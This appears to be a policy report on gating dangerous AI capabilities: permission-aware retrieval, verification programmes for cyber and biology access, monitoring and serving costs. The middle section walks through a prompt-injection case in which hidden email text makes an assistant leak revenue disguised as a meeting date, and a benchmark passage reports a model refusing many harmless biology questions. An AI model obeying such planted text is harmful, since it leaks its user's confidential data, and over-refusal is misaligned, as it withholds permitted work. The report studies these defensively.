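A company can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping restricted files out of training and using retrieval-augmented generation instead. In Özgür and Uygun's version, every document in the database has a label listing the roles that may read it, and the software searches only the documents that the user's role may read. A question about sales salaries therefore retrieves the pay file for the personnel manager but not for the intern, so the model has no pay data to reveal to the intern.

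This method needs only one model, however many permission sets there are. It also works much better when permissions change or the company has to delete something.

| Change | One fine-tuned model under the full-authorisation rule | One expert per collection | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The personnel manager moves to sales | Withdraw her access to the personnel model | Change which experts she may use | Change her file permissions |
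| The company restricts a document that many people could read | Retrain without it, or withdraw the model from everyone who lost access | Retrain the expert that learned it | Change the document's permissions |
| The company has to delete a document | Retrain without it | Retrain one expert | Delete the document and its entry in the search index |

Bhatt and colleagues leave to future work how to handle permission changes in their fine-tuned models. With retrieval, a change takes effect at the next search, provided the index uses up-to-date permissions. If the software copies the access lists only once a night, the personnel manager keeps her old access until the next copy. Deleting a file also doesn't remove text the assistant has already written from it, such as a summary in somebody's inbox.

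Retrieval can't replace training entirely. Tiwari and colleagues argue that retrieval suits specific questions, while fine-tuning is better for teaching a model a company's style, its terminology or patterns spread across many documents. Supplying long documents with every question also makes each answer more expensive. These arguments date from 2023, and models can now take in much longer texts, but a programmer may still want an assistant that has learned how her company writes code.

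The two approaches can work together if the company applies the permission rule to both. This includes the search software, which often uses its own language model to match questions with documents. If the company fine-tunes that model on restricted files, it puts restricted information back into weights that everyone uses.

### When several people can see the answer

Checking the permissions of the person who asks is not enough if other people can read the reply. Suppose the personnel manager asks about sales salaries in a group chat that includes the intern. The software finds that she is allowed to read the pay file, and the assistant posts the answer where the intern can see it.

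Bhatt and colleagues describe a more deliberate attack through an email assistant. Bob sends Alice a message asking her to suggest a day to meet. He also includes hidden text instructing her assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose that number as the date. When Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply, it searches her mailbox, finds that the revenue is $7 million, and suggests meeting on 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends the reply, which tells Bob the figure.

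The retrieval software applied Alice's permissions correctly, since she may read everything it found. A filter on outgoing messages would be unlikely to detect a secret hidden in an ordinary date. Alice's own review of the draft didn't prevent the leak either. The same trick works in a shared document, where Bob can hide an instruction that takes effect when Alice asks the assistant to improve the text.

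Bhatt and colleagues therefore extend their rule so that the assistant may use a document only if everyone who will see the result may read it. If Alice copies Charlie into the email, the software has to check his permissions too. The same rule applies to any fine-tuned model the assistant uses, so if Bob works for another company, the assistant will probably have to fall back on a public model.

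This would stop the attack, but also a lot of useful work. To suggest a day for a meeting, the assistant needs to see Alice's calendar, which Bob presumably can't open. Most replies to outsiders tell them something they couldn't look up themselves. Bhatt and colleagues allow for this by letting Alice give explicit consent when she reviews the draft. For that to protect her, the assistant would have to show her which documents it would use, because the finished reply looks harmless. She would then see why it needs her calendar, but not why it needs Project X's accounts. But people who see many such requests may start approving them without reading.

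The check also covers only the people who have access when the assistant writes the text. If Alice later forwards the email or adds a colleague to the shared document, the new reader can see text based on files he isn't allowed to open. The company could give the text the same restrictions as its sources, but then a single confidential source would restrict the whole document.

Retrieval enforces the right limits only if the permissions it follows are accurate. Bhatt and colleagues note that access lists can be wrong and that companies need to find and correct the errors. An old pay file that anyone may open does little harm while nobody knows where it is, but an assistant that searches every permitted file will find it when the intern asks about salaries.

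## How are users verified, and who is left out?

File permissions work inside a company because the employer already knows its staff. An AI company that sells access to dangerous skills has to decide which strangers to trust, whether it gates one model or trains separate versions. If OpenAI mistakenly approved a criminal for GPT-6 Cyber, that version would help him break into computers, and so would Mythos if Anthropic made the same mistake.

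By late 2026 both companies had detailed admission rules for cybersecurity. Their rules for biology were much thinner.

### Anthropic's three tiers for security work

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program originally had one level of access and covered only some Opus and Sonnet models. On 2 September 2026, Anthropic told one applicant in an email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, that it had adjusted the safeguards on the applicant's accounts "to allow for the cyber use cases you described".

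On 6 October, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced, three tiers replaced the single level, and the programme began to include Mythos. The help page Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the October rules:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
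| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and other attack tools | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations only | Up to 25 |

An applicant for Specialized Access, the top tier, has to show that it is authorized to test systems such as power grids and list the work that Red Team Access would still block. Anthropic reviews each of these applications with the US government. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify a company, because most of its security staff defend the grid, which Defense Access covers.

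No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock a service offline, physical damage, extortion or election interference. Anthropic also prohibits any request with a stated malicious purpose. The biology safeguards stay on in every tier, so a penetration tester doesn't gain access to virology knowledge.

Anthropic approves the organisation, which then chooses the staff who get access. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes how this works for companies that use the API. An administrator assigns the programme to a workspace, a section of the company's account with its own members, and only requests from that workspace get the looser safeguards. In the two higher tiers, the administrator may add only people on the team named in the application. Every administrator also counts towards the company's seat limit. If the company exceeds that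 limit, even by one person, all its workspaces lose access until it removes somebody.

Control is weakest on Team plans, which smaller companies use. Defense Access applies to every user on a Team plan, including people who do no security work, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of least privilege.

### OpenAI's routes into Daybreak

OpenAI has separate routes into Daybreak for individuals and organisations but lists none for governments, so a public agency presumably applies as an organisation. Anthropic specifies what a government's testing team must supply, including its leader's name and confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

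Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. Since 1 October 2026, they have also needed a physical security key, a small device that they register and use to sign in. The security settings that require the key also turn off passwords and codes sent by text message. A passkey saved on a phone does not meet the requirement, because OpenAI wants one that nobody can copy off the device.

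Organisations go through a separate review, and OpenAI may ask about their security expertise and the work they plan to do. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, and they need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

Approval takes effect only once someone switches Daybreak on. For the API, an owner of the organisation's account must enable it for a specific project other than the default one. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, an administrator grants access by role, and the user then turns on a toggle before making a request. Software that calls some of the newer models must also request the looser safeguards in each call, or the standard ones apply.

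These controls are more precise than those of Anthropic's workspaces, because an approved tester can keep the standard safeguards on for ordinary work. They are better at preventing accidents than abuse, since anyone allowed to use the switch can also misuse it.

### One tester's application

For example, a tester might work at a four-person firm that clients pay to break into their systems. The firm uses Claude through Google's cloud platform and wants Red Team Access under the October rules.

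Even though the firm is a Google customer, the tester has to create an account with Anthropic, then run a command that links the firm's Google project and proves that she administers it. If the firm had used Amazon Bedrock instead, it would probably have had to wait, because the programme normally requires people to review automated safety warnings and Bedrock does not yet support that.

She submits one application for the whole firm, with its legal name, address and registration number. She needs her own government-issued photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. A better-known firm could prove its trade with a single item, such as a recognised testing accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly listed vulnerability. Hers has neither, so it must supply all of the following:

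- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

The firm must also attest that it runs background checks, controls the devices its staff use and restricts outgoing network traffic.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that while it waits for Red Team Access. Once Anthropic approves Red Team Access, the tester turns it on for the Google project, accepts extra safety terms and enables data sharing with Anthropic. Mythos becomes available about five working days after approval.

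She still can't use any of this on a client's systems, because the approval covers only the firm's own code, products and infrastructure. Nearly all of a testing firm's work is for clients, so the firm needs a second approval to offer a managed service. That takes about another week. Her colleagues may then use Claude on a client's behalf, but they must review the results before handing them over. The client may not prompt the model or see its raw output.

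Suppose that a few months later the firm builds a website where clients can question the model directly. Anthropic treats this as grounds for removing the firm's access. It may also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, which it can do by changing the firm's permissions. The firm could keep using the public models with their standard safeguards. A rejected applicant may try again after seven days, but the rules describe no appeal for a firm that loses access halfway through a client's job.

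Individuals in Daybreak can lose access without misusing anything. OpenAI may withdraw approval if a user turns off the required account security or no longer has a qualifying key registered. To regain access, the user must correct the problem, verify her identity again and wait for a new review. Support staff can't overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

OpenAI has also removed people because of its own mistake. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, it withdrew access from the affected individual Blue accounts, apologised and asked their owners to reapply, without promising to readmit them. Quick revocation is valuable when an account is dangerous, but a provider's error can then quickly interrupt legitimate work too.

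### What approval can't prevent

A physical security key protects well against someone who has tricked a user into revealing her password. API keys are weaker because they are strings of text that a program sends with its requests, and anyone who copies one can use it, as with SudoLM's secret key. Under Anthropic's October rules, Defense Access allows only API keys that expire within seven days, so a thief could use a stolen key for up to a week. From 15 December 2026, that tier will stop accepting API keys and will require sign-in methods that resist phishing. In Anthropic's own console, the two higher tiers already require companies to turn off API keys.

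Deliberate sharing is harder to stop. A tester can lend a friend his security key, or simply type the friend's question himself.

An employee may also misuse access that he obtained honestly. Anthropic asks organisations to attest to background checks, so the quality of the checks depends on the employer. The limit on seats reduces the number of people who could misuse access, and restrictions on outgoing traffic may keep the model from reaching some targets. But if a penetration tester decides to attack a company that hasn't hired him, his requests will look much like the ones he sends every day. An in-house team promises in its application that someone will authorise every test, but this general promise doesn't let Anthropic check the permission for each target.

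Wybitul's verification levels don't establish intent either. Evidence of past work helps more than a passport does, because someone with clients and a professional certificate has a career to lose, but it doesn't show what that person will do later. A rule against stated malicious intent excludes only users who state it.

### Monitoring, and the objection to it

Because approval leaves these gaps, providers also watch what approved users do. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its cyber programme so that it can detect and limit misuse. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and people review the flags by default. Stored conversations could reveal a decomposition attack even if the attacker spread the questions over several days.

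The privacy objection is serious in cybersecurity because a penetration tester's conversations may describe unpatched holes in a client's systems, and a stored copy gives attackers another place to look for them. The ARC Prize Foundation refused to run its private test on Fable because of a 30-day retention rule.

Business customers also complained, and in September 2026 Anthropic responded by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. This system keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls, and the customer's own staff normally do any human review. Anthropic planned to phase it in from the autumn. In the meantime, it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, under which Anthropic keeps no copy of their conversations. The October rules extended zero data retention to the models in the cyber programme for organisations that already had an exemption for Fable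 or Mythos.

This largely answers the privacy objection, but it weakens monitoring when the customer is dishonest. A company has good reason to investigate a warning if an outsider has stolen an employee's account. But when the company itself is attacking its competitors, it will be reviewing its own conduct, so catching the misuse depends mostly on the automated detection.

Small firms also benefit less. The October exemption covers only internal use, so the four-person firm apparently can't use it for client work, the source of its most sensitive data.

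OpenAI handles data retention separately from Daybreak, so approval for one doesn't include the other. A customer that has zero data retention and wants GPT-6 Cyber must first set up a system called Private Safety Processing.

### What should a verified biologist be able to ask?

Biologists have had fewer ways to get access. In late August 2026, Anthropic was still limiting biologists and chemists on its discounted plan for scientists to Opus models. In September, it reported that it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, in partnership with the US government, and expected to open enrolment to more scientists soon. Participants get Mythos 5.1 with all safeguards outside the life sciences still in place.

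An undated OpenAI help page describes a special access programme for biology that admits only selected institutions with service agreements. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety, security and planned use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons. Asking about planned use at least addresses why an applicant wants the knowledge, although the applicant supplies the explanation.

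In July, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) made a more precise proposal in *BioTIER*, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Experts wrote 542 questions and sorted them into three groups, each with its own rule for access.

| Group | Questions | Examples of the subject matter | Who should get answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Obtaining live dangerous pathogens, evading the screening of DNA orders | Nobody except vetted researchers who test whether the safeguards work |
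| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | General methods of engineering viruses and measuring pathogens | Verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work |
| Related biology | 144 | Ordinary biology and general questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

The proposal combines several of the arrangements. Developers would filter the first group out of the training data and also have the model refuse questions about it, while only verified users would have access to the second. An extra label marks questions about particularly dangerous pathogens, so a provider could withhold the answers even from verified scientists.

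The vaccine researcher's question about surface proteins is general immunology, so it would probably belong in the open group. Wybitul required a biosafety certificate for the same subject. Verifying users can't settle this kind of disagreement, because someone first has to decide which knowledge requires verification.

Current models differ widely in which questions they refuse. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 of them as an unverified user would encounter them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the questions in the two restricted groups, the highest rate of any model, but it answered only 76.3% of the open questions, while most models answered more than 98%. Sonnet's mistakes were mainly on subjects close to the boundary between open and restricted, where a working virologist would notice them most.

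DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights anyone can download, answered 379 of the 398 restricted questions. The benchmark didn't measure whether the answers were correct, and a weaker model may give worse help. Still, strict verification at one company does little to stop a person who can get a good enough answer elsewhere.

The study also found that checks on institutional affiliation exist in neighbouring fields, but nobody had systematically deployed them for AI and biosecurity. Anthropic began enrolments later, but this is an early effort at one company. Marshall and colleagues list the obstacles as shared or faked credentials, uneven oversight between institutions and the difficulty of verifying intent. The cyber programmes have run into most of the same problems.

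### Who gets left out?

People who don belong to an institution have the fewest options. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, and as of late 2026 Daybreak Blue did not loosen the standard safeguards on Astra or the GPT-6.2 models. An independent researcher could therefore get looser safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but, barring an exception, not on OpenAI's strongest models. OpenAI says it is working to extend Blue to Astra. Anthropic offers individuals more access, since those with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2, though not to develop exploits.

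The evidence Anthropic asks of small firms also disadvantages newcomers. A firm founded six months ago fails the registration rule, and a tester working alone can't name two certified staff. But a firm can replace all of that evidence with recent credit, in its own name, for a publicly listed vulnerability. This alternative is fair because it rewards skill instead of size.

Access also depends on location. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations and was working with the US government to admit others. The October rules accept CHECK, a British accreditation for testing firms, which suggests that foreign firms can now apply. However, a foreign team that tests its own country's power grid would need a review involving the US government. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and it can't approve anyone whose account is outside the regions it serves.

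These decisions can affect which security companies succeed. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies used to get most of their advantage from talent and data, but access to the best models now matters too. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This aim is sensible, but it probably favours companies that are already important.

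Anthropic has a further conflict of interest because it sells its own vulnerability scanner, Claude Security, and also decides what competitors may sell using the programme's models. Under the October rules, other companies can apply to build defensive products on these models only if their customers can't direct the model. Anthropic has good safety reasons for this restriction, and its own scanner limits customers in a similar way.

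The providers still have a strong case for choosing who gets access. Anthropic argues that defenders need the most powerful tools, even though its public models have to block most cyber work. If it treated everyone alike, it would have to either give attackers those tools or deny them to the people who protect hospitals and banks. Access has also widened quickly. By June, Anthropic had extended Mythos Preview to more than 200 companies and governments, and in October it let individuals apply for Mythos. Axios pointed out that selective access also lets the companies make money from models they consider too risky to sell to everyone.

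That case supports having a selection process, but someone other than the seller could run it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that national AI safety institutes and an international standards body should set the tiers and the evidence each one requires. They accept that developers can act faster, but object that developers' decisions aren't independently checked. Regulators have more authority, though they tend to be slow and to use crude thresholds.

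An independent body would remove the commercial conflict of interest, and it could hear appeals from people a provider has rejected or removed. It would still need enough expert staff to check a four-person firm's papers in weeks instead of months. If national institutes ran the process, they might favour their own citizens, so applicants in other countries may not benefit.

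## What does each arrangement cost to build and run?

Checking applicants costs about the same whether approved users get looser settings on a shared model or a separate model. Most other costs depend on the arrangement. A provider with separate versions has to train, test and run each one, while a provider with one gated model has to pay for classifiers and deal with their mistakes.

### Training and storing the weights

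If every version needs its own full training run, training is by far the largest extra cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of building a leading system in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Roland and colleagues called separate models prohibitively costly, citing a 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues, which projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. That projection extrapolated from past growth, so the 2026 figure is a better guide to what developers pay now.

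Starting from a finished base model is far cheaper than training from scratch. OpenAI charges $25 per million training tokens to fine-tune GPT-4.1, an older model, according to its price list, *Flagship models*. At that price, one pass through 40 million tokens, the amount GRAM's main experiment used for each restricted subject, would cost $1,000. OpenAI almost certainly spent far more on GPT-6 Cyber, since teaching a model to write working exploits takes more than showing it text. But even $5 million would be only 1% of the cost of a $500 million training run.

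Disk space is cheap, and a trillion weights at one byte each fit on an ordinary one-terabyte drive. The expensive part is the memory on AI chips, which has to hold the weights whenever the model is running. Five complete copies need five times as much of this memory as one, but modules add much less. The main GRAM network had 800 million weights and each of its four modules had about 49 million, so the modules together needed about a quarter as much memory as another copy would.

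The provider also has to secure every version. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. With more versions, those measures have to cover more files and machines.

### Why does a small group's own model waste hardware?

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. With only a few users, the reading takes longer than the arithmetic. So the software groups many users' requests into a batch, and the chips read each weight once for the whole batch.

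Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and a group of chips can read 20 terabytes a second. One pass through the weights then takes a twentieth of a second, so a single user gets 20 tokens a second. If 100 users share the batch, each pass serves all of them, and the chips produce about 2,000 tokens a second in total at nearly the same hardware cost. Adding users stops increasing the total when the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, or when the users' conversations fill the remaining memory.

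Requests can share a batch only if they use the same weights. A penetration tester's request to GPT-6 Cyber can't share a batch with an accountant's request to Astra, even if both arrive at the same time. A version with few users therefore runs small batches, and its chips sit idle for much of the night.

The amount wasted depends on the provider's size as well as the group's. Suppose a provider would need 200 hosts to serve everyone from one set of weights, where a host is a cluster of machines that holds one copy of the model. A group with 1% of the traffic would use two of those hosts. With its own version, the group may need four to cover busy hours and breakdowns. That doubles the cost of serving the group but adds only 1% to the provider's total bill.

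A smaller provider might need only 20 hosts in total. The same 1% would fill a fifth of one host, but the group's own version would still need one host and a spare, which is ten times as much hardware as the traffic requires. Giving four such groups their own versions would raise the provider's serving bill by 36%.

A provider can fill quiet hours with work that isn't urgent. OpenAI takes 30% off the price of some general models if the customer can wait up to two hours, and 40% off if the customer can wait up to eight. But OpenAI doesn't offer its batch service for GPT-6 Cyber, and a small group of approved testers would probably have less non-urgent work anyway.

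### How can many adapters share one base?

Adapters avoid most of this waste because most of the calculation is the same for everyone. Let x be the numbers that represent one user's text at some point in the network, and W a block of the base model's weights. A LoRA adapter adds two thin blocks, A and B, so the result is

y = xW + xAB

The chips can calculate xW for the whole batch in one pass, whichever adapters the users need. They then calculate xAB separately for each user and add it to xW. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. With a typical inner width of 16, A and B together contain 320,000, or about 0.3% as many.

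S-LoRA, a system that Sheng and colleagues described in 2024, could do this for thousands of adapters on a single processor. It keeps all the adapters in the server's ordinary memory and copies onto the processor only those that current requests need. Its throughput was up to four times that of vLLM, a widely used serving program that had only basic support for adapters at the time.

A vaccine laboratory with its own adapter can share machines with other users. Sharing should also work for GRAM's modules, since the core does most of the computation for every user. One gated model is even simpler to run, because all requests use the same weights.

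Adapters are cheap partly because they are small, but their size also limits what they can learn. Roland and colleagues warn that adapters may lack the capacity for subjects on the scale of pre-training. The adapters worked well with 40 million tokens per subject, but a provider that wanted to keep most of biology out of its base model might need much larger ones, which would cost more to train and run.

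### Which safety tests have to be repeated?

Shared weights also reduce the amount of testing needed. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it had run its automated alignment assessment for behaviour such as deception and cooperation with misuse on Mythos 5. It expected similar results from Fable because the underlying model was the same. The September system card for version 5.1 covers both configurations in more than 200 pages, and Anthropic states which one each test used. It tested Mythos to measure what the model could do and Fable to see what ordinary customers would experience.

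This is sound for tests of the model itself, because testing the less restricted configuration gives a more cautious estimate of what the model can do and tends to do. If the model can't design a dangerous virus with the safeguards off, adding a classifier won't give it that ability.

But the provider still has to test everything that depends on the safeguards:

| Question | Can one result cover both configurations? |
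|---|---|
| What dangerous tasks can the model do? | Yes, if the test ran with safeguards off |
| Does the model deceive users or exceed its instructions? | Mostly |
| Do the classifiers block what they should? | No |
| How hard are they to get past? | No |
| How much harmless work do they interrupt? | No |
| What happens when another model takes over a blocked task? | No |
| Does lifting one safeguard leave the others in place? | No |

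The second answer is only "mostly" because the setup around a model also affects its behaviour. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions that Anthropic adds on Claude.ai than without them. Fallback adds a further complication, so Anthropic examined its effect separately in the alignment assessment.

Further training can change any of a model's test results. In the previous generation, for example, nobody could have predicted from Sol's scores alone where GPT-5.6-Cyber would do better or worse. OpenAI therefore can't apply Astra's results to GPT-6 Cyber. It separately measured GPT-6 Cyber's hacking ability, gave the model its own risk rating and tested whether it stayed within its authorised targets.

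Adapters and modules fall in between. The base needs one full set of tests, but each adapter or module changes the model's behaviour, and a combination may behave differently from its parts. For example, switching on four adapters at once badly hurt performance on general text, though GRAM's modules combined much better. A provider serving five groups can test every combination it sells. With ten modules there are 1,024 possible combinations, so it would have to test a sample and hope that the rest behaved similarly.

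Testing a gate takes a lot of computing but costs little compared with a training run. OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, or about 80 A100 chips running for a year, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. The search continues after release, and human testers cost extra.

### What do updates and retirement cost?

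A provider pays for many of these things again whenever it updates the model. OpenAI, for example, released three leading general models in just over four months. Its *Changelog* dates GPT-5.6 Sol to 9 July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra to 3 September. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks when software loses support. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Cyber only 12 days before that.

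If OpenAI wants a special version of every general model, it has to repeat the specialised training and the tests each time. If it skips a model, approved users have to stay on an older special version. A provider with one gated model has less to repeat, though it still has to check that its classifiers work on the new weights. A classifier that reads the model's internal activity will probably need retraining, since that activity changes with the weights.

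Old versions also cost money until the provider shuts them down. On 5 November, the day it released GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 1 February 2027, after about nine months of availability. OpenAI recommends that the preview's users move to "the most capable cyber model available to you", which may not be GPT-6 Cyber, since that requires further approval.

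OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a general model, but only three for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. GPT-5.5-Cyber's users got 88 days, which was generous for a preview but about half the time a general customer would have to test a replacement and move their work to it.

Customers' own fine-tuned copies also depend on the base model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 in its API on 14 January 2027, along with every copy that customers have fine-tuned from it. Eight days earlier, OpenAI will end new fine-tuning jobs on its self-service platform, so a company that relies on such a copy can't make a replacement there. The company will have to adapt a model another way or use a general one.

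An old version with few users may not stay in service for long. When OpenAI decided to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, only 0.1% of daily users still chose it, according to Tech Digest's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o and other older ChatGPT models in February 2026* (2026). In its *Deprecation notice* (2026) for a group of API models, OpenAI gave reliability and simpler model selection as its reasons. It didn't mention idle hardware, but versions with few users plainly burden the provider in several ways.

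A gated service can also depend on old models. Anthropic has to keep running the two Opus models that answer Fable's blocked requests, or choose replacements and test the fallback again. Keeping the old models running costs little while many customers use them for other work, but it will cost more as those customers stop using them.

### What does the gate itself cost?

An external gate costs money to run because classifiers must check the traffic, though a two-stage design like Anthropic's reduces the cost. The provider also needs people to write the rules, collect examples and fix the classifiers after someone gets past them.

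Customers bear much of the loss from false positives. Suppose blocked requests take two hours a year from each of 100,000 people whose time is worth $50 an hour. Their lost time is worth $10 million a year, but none of that appears in the provider's accounts unless they complain or leave. Fallback reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it, and a biologist who encountered it all day might well cancel.

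Separate versions have false positives too, and these are harder to notice. When a data filter removes harmless immunology along with dangerous virology, every user of the public version loses the immunology, and no refusal or log entry shows that it is missing.

Every arrangement needs staff to verify applicants. If 2,000 organisations apply in a year and each application takes a reviewer ten hours at $100 an hour, the reviews cost $2 million. A more careful process might cost several times that, but the cost would still be small compared with that of training. Finding enough reviewers who can judge a testing firm's papers or a laboratory's biosafety record is probably harder than paying them.

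### A worked example with five profiles

This example assumes a provider that restricts four subjects and uses its model for a year. The public accounts for 96% of the traffic and gets none of the restricted subjects. Four small groups each account for 1% and get one subject each. The amounts below are assumptions, in millions of dollars, chosen to be plausible for a leading company.

| Symbol | Meaning | Amount |
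|---|---|---|
| T | One full training run | 500 |
| L | Finding the restricted text in the training data | 5 |
| F | Further training of one complete copy | 5 |
| A | Training one adapter | 1 |
| M | Engineering to make modular training work at full size | 20 |
| S | Serving all the traffic on 200 well-used hosts at $1 million each | 200 |
| H | Two extra hosts for each small group with its own weights | 2 |
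| R | Extra work to run adapters or modules | 1 |
| E | Full safety tests for one set of weights | 10 |
| e | Shorter tests for a profile that shares most of its weights | 3 |
| C | Classifiers: 10 to run, 5 to build and 5 to test | 20 |

The figure for L follows O'Brien and colleagues, whose filter used less than 1% of the training compute. R is rounded up and based on the assumption that an adapter or module adds 10% to the work on the 4% of traffic that uses one. M is the least certain number, because nobody has built GRAM into a commercial model.

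If n is the number of profiles, the costs are:

| Arrangement | Formula | Total for n = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Five filtered runs | nT + L + S + (n − 1)H + nE | 2,763 |
| One base with five fine-tuned copies | T + L + nF + S + (n − 1)H + nE | 788 |
| One base with adapters | T + L + (n − 1)A + S + R + E + (n − 1)e | 732 |
| One modular run | T + L + M + S + R + E + (n − 1)e | 748 |
| One gated model | T + S + E + C | 730 |

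In the second and third arrangements, the base model is trained without the restricted subjects. The public uses the base model with no adapter, so five profiles need only four adapters. Verification and the harm from wrongly withheld knowledge would add to every total. The example assumes they are equal across the arrangements because nobody has measured both kinds of mistake on the same model.

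Filtering costs nearly four times as much as the alternatives, and almost all the difference is in training. Roland and colleagues estimate that GRAM cuts training costs fivefold for five profiles. Total costs fall less, by a factor of about 3.7, because a modular model still has to serve the same traffic.

The other four totals are within 8% of each other, which is much less than the uncertainty in the assumptions. The gated model is cheapest by only $2 million, which isn't a good reason to choose it. If the classifiers added 25% to the cost of serving instead of 5%, the gated total would rise to $770 million, and both adapters and modules would be cheaper.

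The example also favours separation by assuming that separate versions need no classifiers for these subjects. That is optimistic, since a filtered model can read restricted material through a search tool, and OpenAI gates Astra even though it has a special cyber version. A provider that kept its classifiers would pay for them in every row. Adapters would then cost $22 million more than the gate alone, modules $38 million more, and fine-tuned copies $78 million more. These are small amounts for a company that spends $500 million on training. Cost is therefore a weaker objection to separation than it first appears, except for separate full runs. Doubts about whether adapters and modules work in leading models matter more.

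### Do list prices show the difference in cost?

The companies' prices seem at first to support the case for sharing weights. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists the same prices for Mythos. OpenAI charges much more for its cyber model than for its general ones.

| Model | Who may use it | Input | Output |
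|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Everyone | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Approved users | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Everyone | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Everyone | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Rosalind | Approved life scientists | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Approved security organisations | $20 | $100 |

GPT-6 Cyber costs twice as much as GPT-6 Astra, the general model it is based on. In the earlier generation, OpenAI's rate card for business customers lists Daybreak Blue at $4 and $20, the same as the general GPT-5.6 Sol, whose weights it shares. Daybreak Red, which uses specially trained models, also costs more than the general model, at $12.50 and $75.

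But Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised model for life sciences, costs no more than Astra. If special training and a small group of users forced the price up, Rosalind should be expensive too. OpenAI may charge more for GPT-6 Cyber because penetration testers will pay more, because it wants to limit demand, or because the model costs more to run, but we can't tell which from the price alone.

Prices also change for reasons unrelated to the number of versions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna, a small general model, on 9 July and cut its price by 80% from 30 July. The cost of running Luna is very unlikely to have fallen that much in three weeks. In August, as a promotion, OpenAI reduced Sol's price from $5 to $4 for input and from $30 to $20 for output. Red had cost exactly two and a half times as much as Sol, and it now costs about three times as much for input and almost four times as much for output,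 although nothing in the rate card suggests that Red became more expensive to run.

OpenAI sells the same model at very different prices. GPT-6 Astra costs half its standard rate on the cheapest service and six times that rate on the fastest. Some of the difference reflects OpenAI's costs, because faster answers generally require smaller batches. On the second-fastest service, Astra costs $20 and $100, the same as GPT-6 Cyber's standard price. A buyer who compared only those prices would conclude that the special version costs nothing extra.

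### What would change the ranking?

The number of profiles affects cost most in arrangements that train or store a complete model for each one. In the example, every additional fine-tuned copy costs $17 million for training, tests and idle hardware, so 100 copies would cost $1.7 billion. An additional profile built from existing modules costs $3 million to test. Adding a profile to a gated model may cost very little if the classifiers already detect the subject. A company whose staff have hundreds of different permission sets therefore can't sensibly give each set its own copy.

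Separate full runs are more affordable when there are only two profiles. In the example, a filtered public version and a full version for approved users would together cost $1,227 million, compared with $730 million for the gated model. Some governments and very large companies could afford the two versions.

Separate weights cost less per user as the group gets larger. A group with 20% of the traffic would fill 40 of the 200 hosts and run large batches, so a spare host or two would add little to its costs. If its users needed only a narrow set of skills, a smaller model might serve them for less than the shared one. Adapters or a gate suit very small groups better, particularly at small providers.

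Frequent updates favour arrangements that share most of their weights. Suppose the provider updates the model four more times in the year through further training rather than a full run. Each update of the five copies costs $75 million, because the provider has to train and test every copy. An update costs $31 million with adapters, $27 million with modules and $25 million with a gate, including new work on the classifiers. This brings the yearly totals to $1,088 million for the copies, $856 million for both adapters and modules, and $830 million for the gate. These savings on updates would matter little to a provider that updated its model only once every two years.

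The loss from a single leak could outweigh all of this. If a safer arrangement reduces the yearly probability of a serious leak from p₁ to p₂, and the leak would cause damage D, the extra expense is worthwhile when

(p₁ − p₂) × D > extra cost

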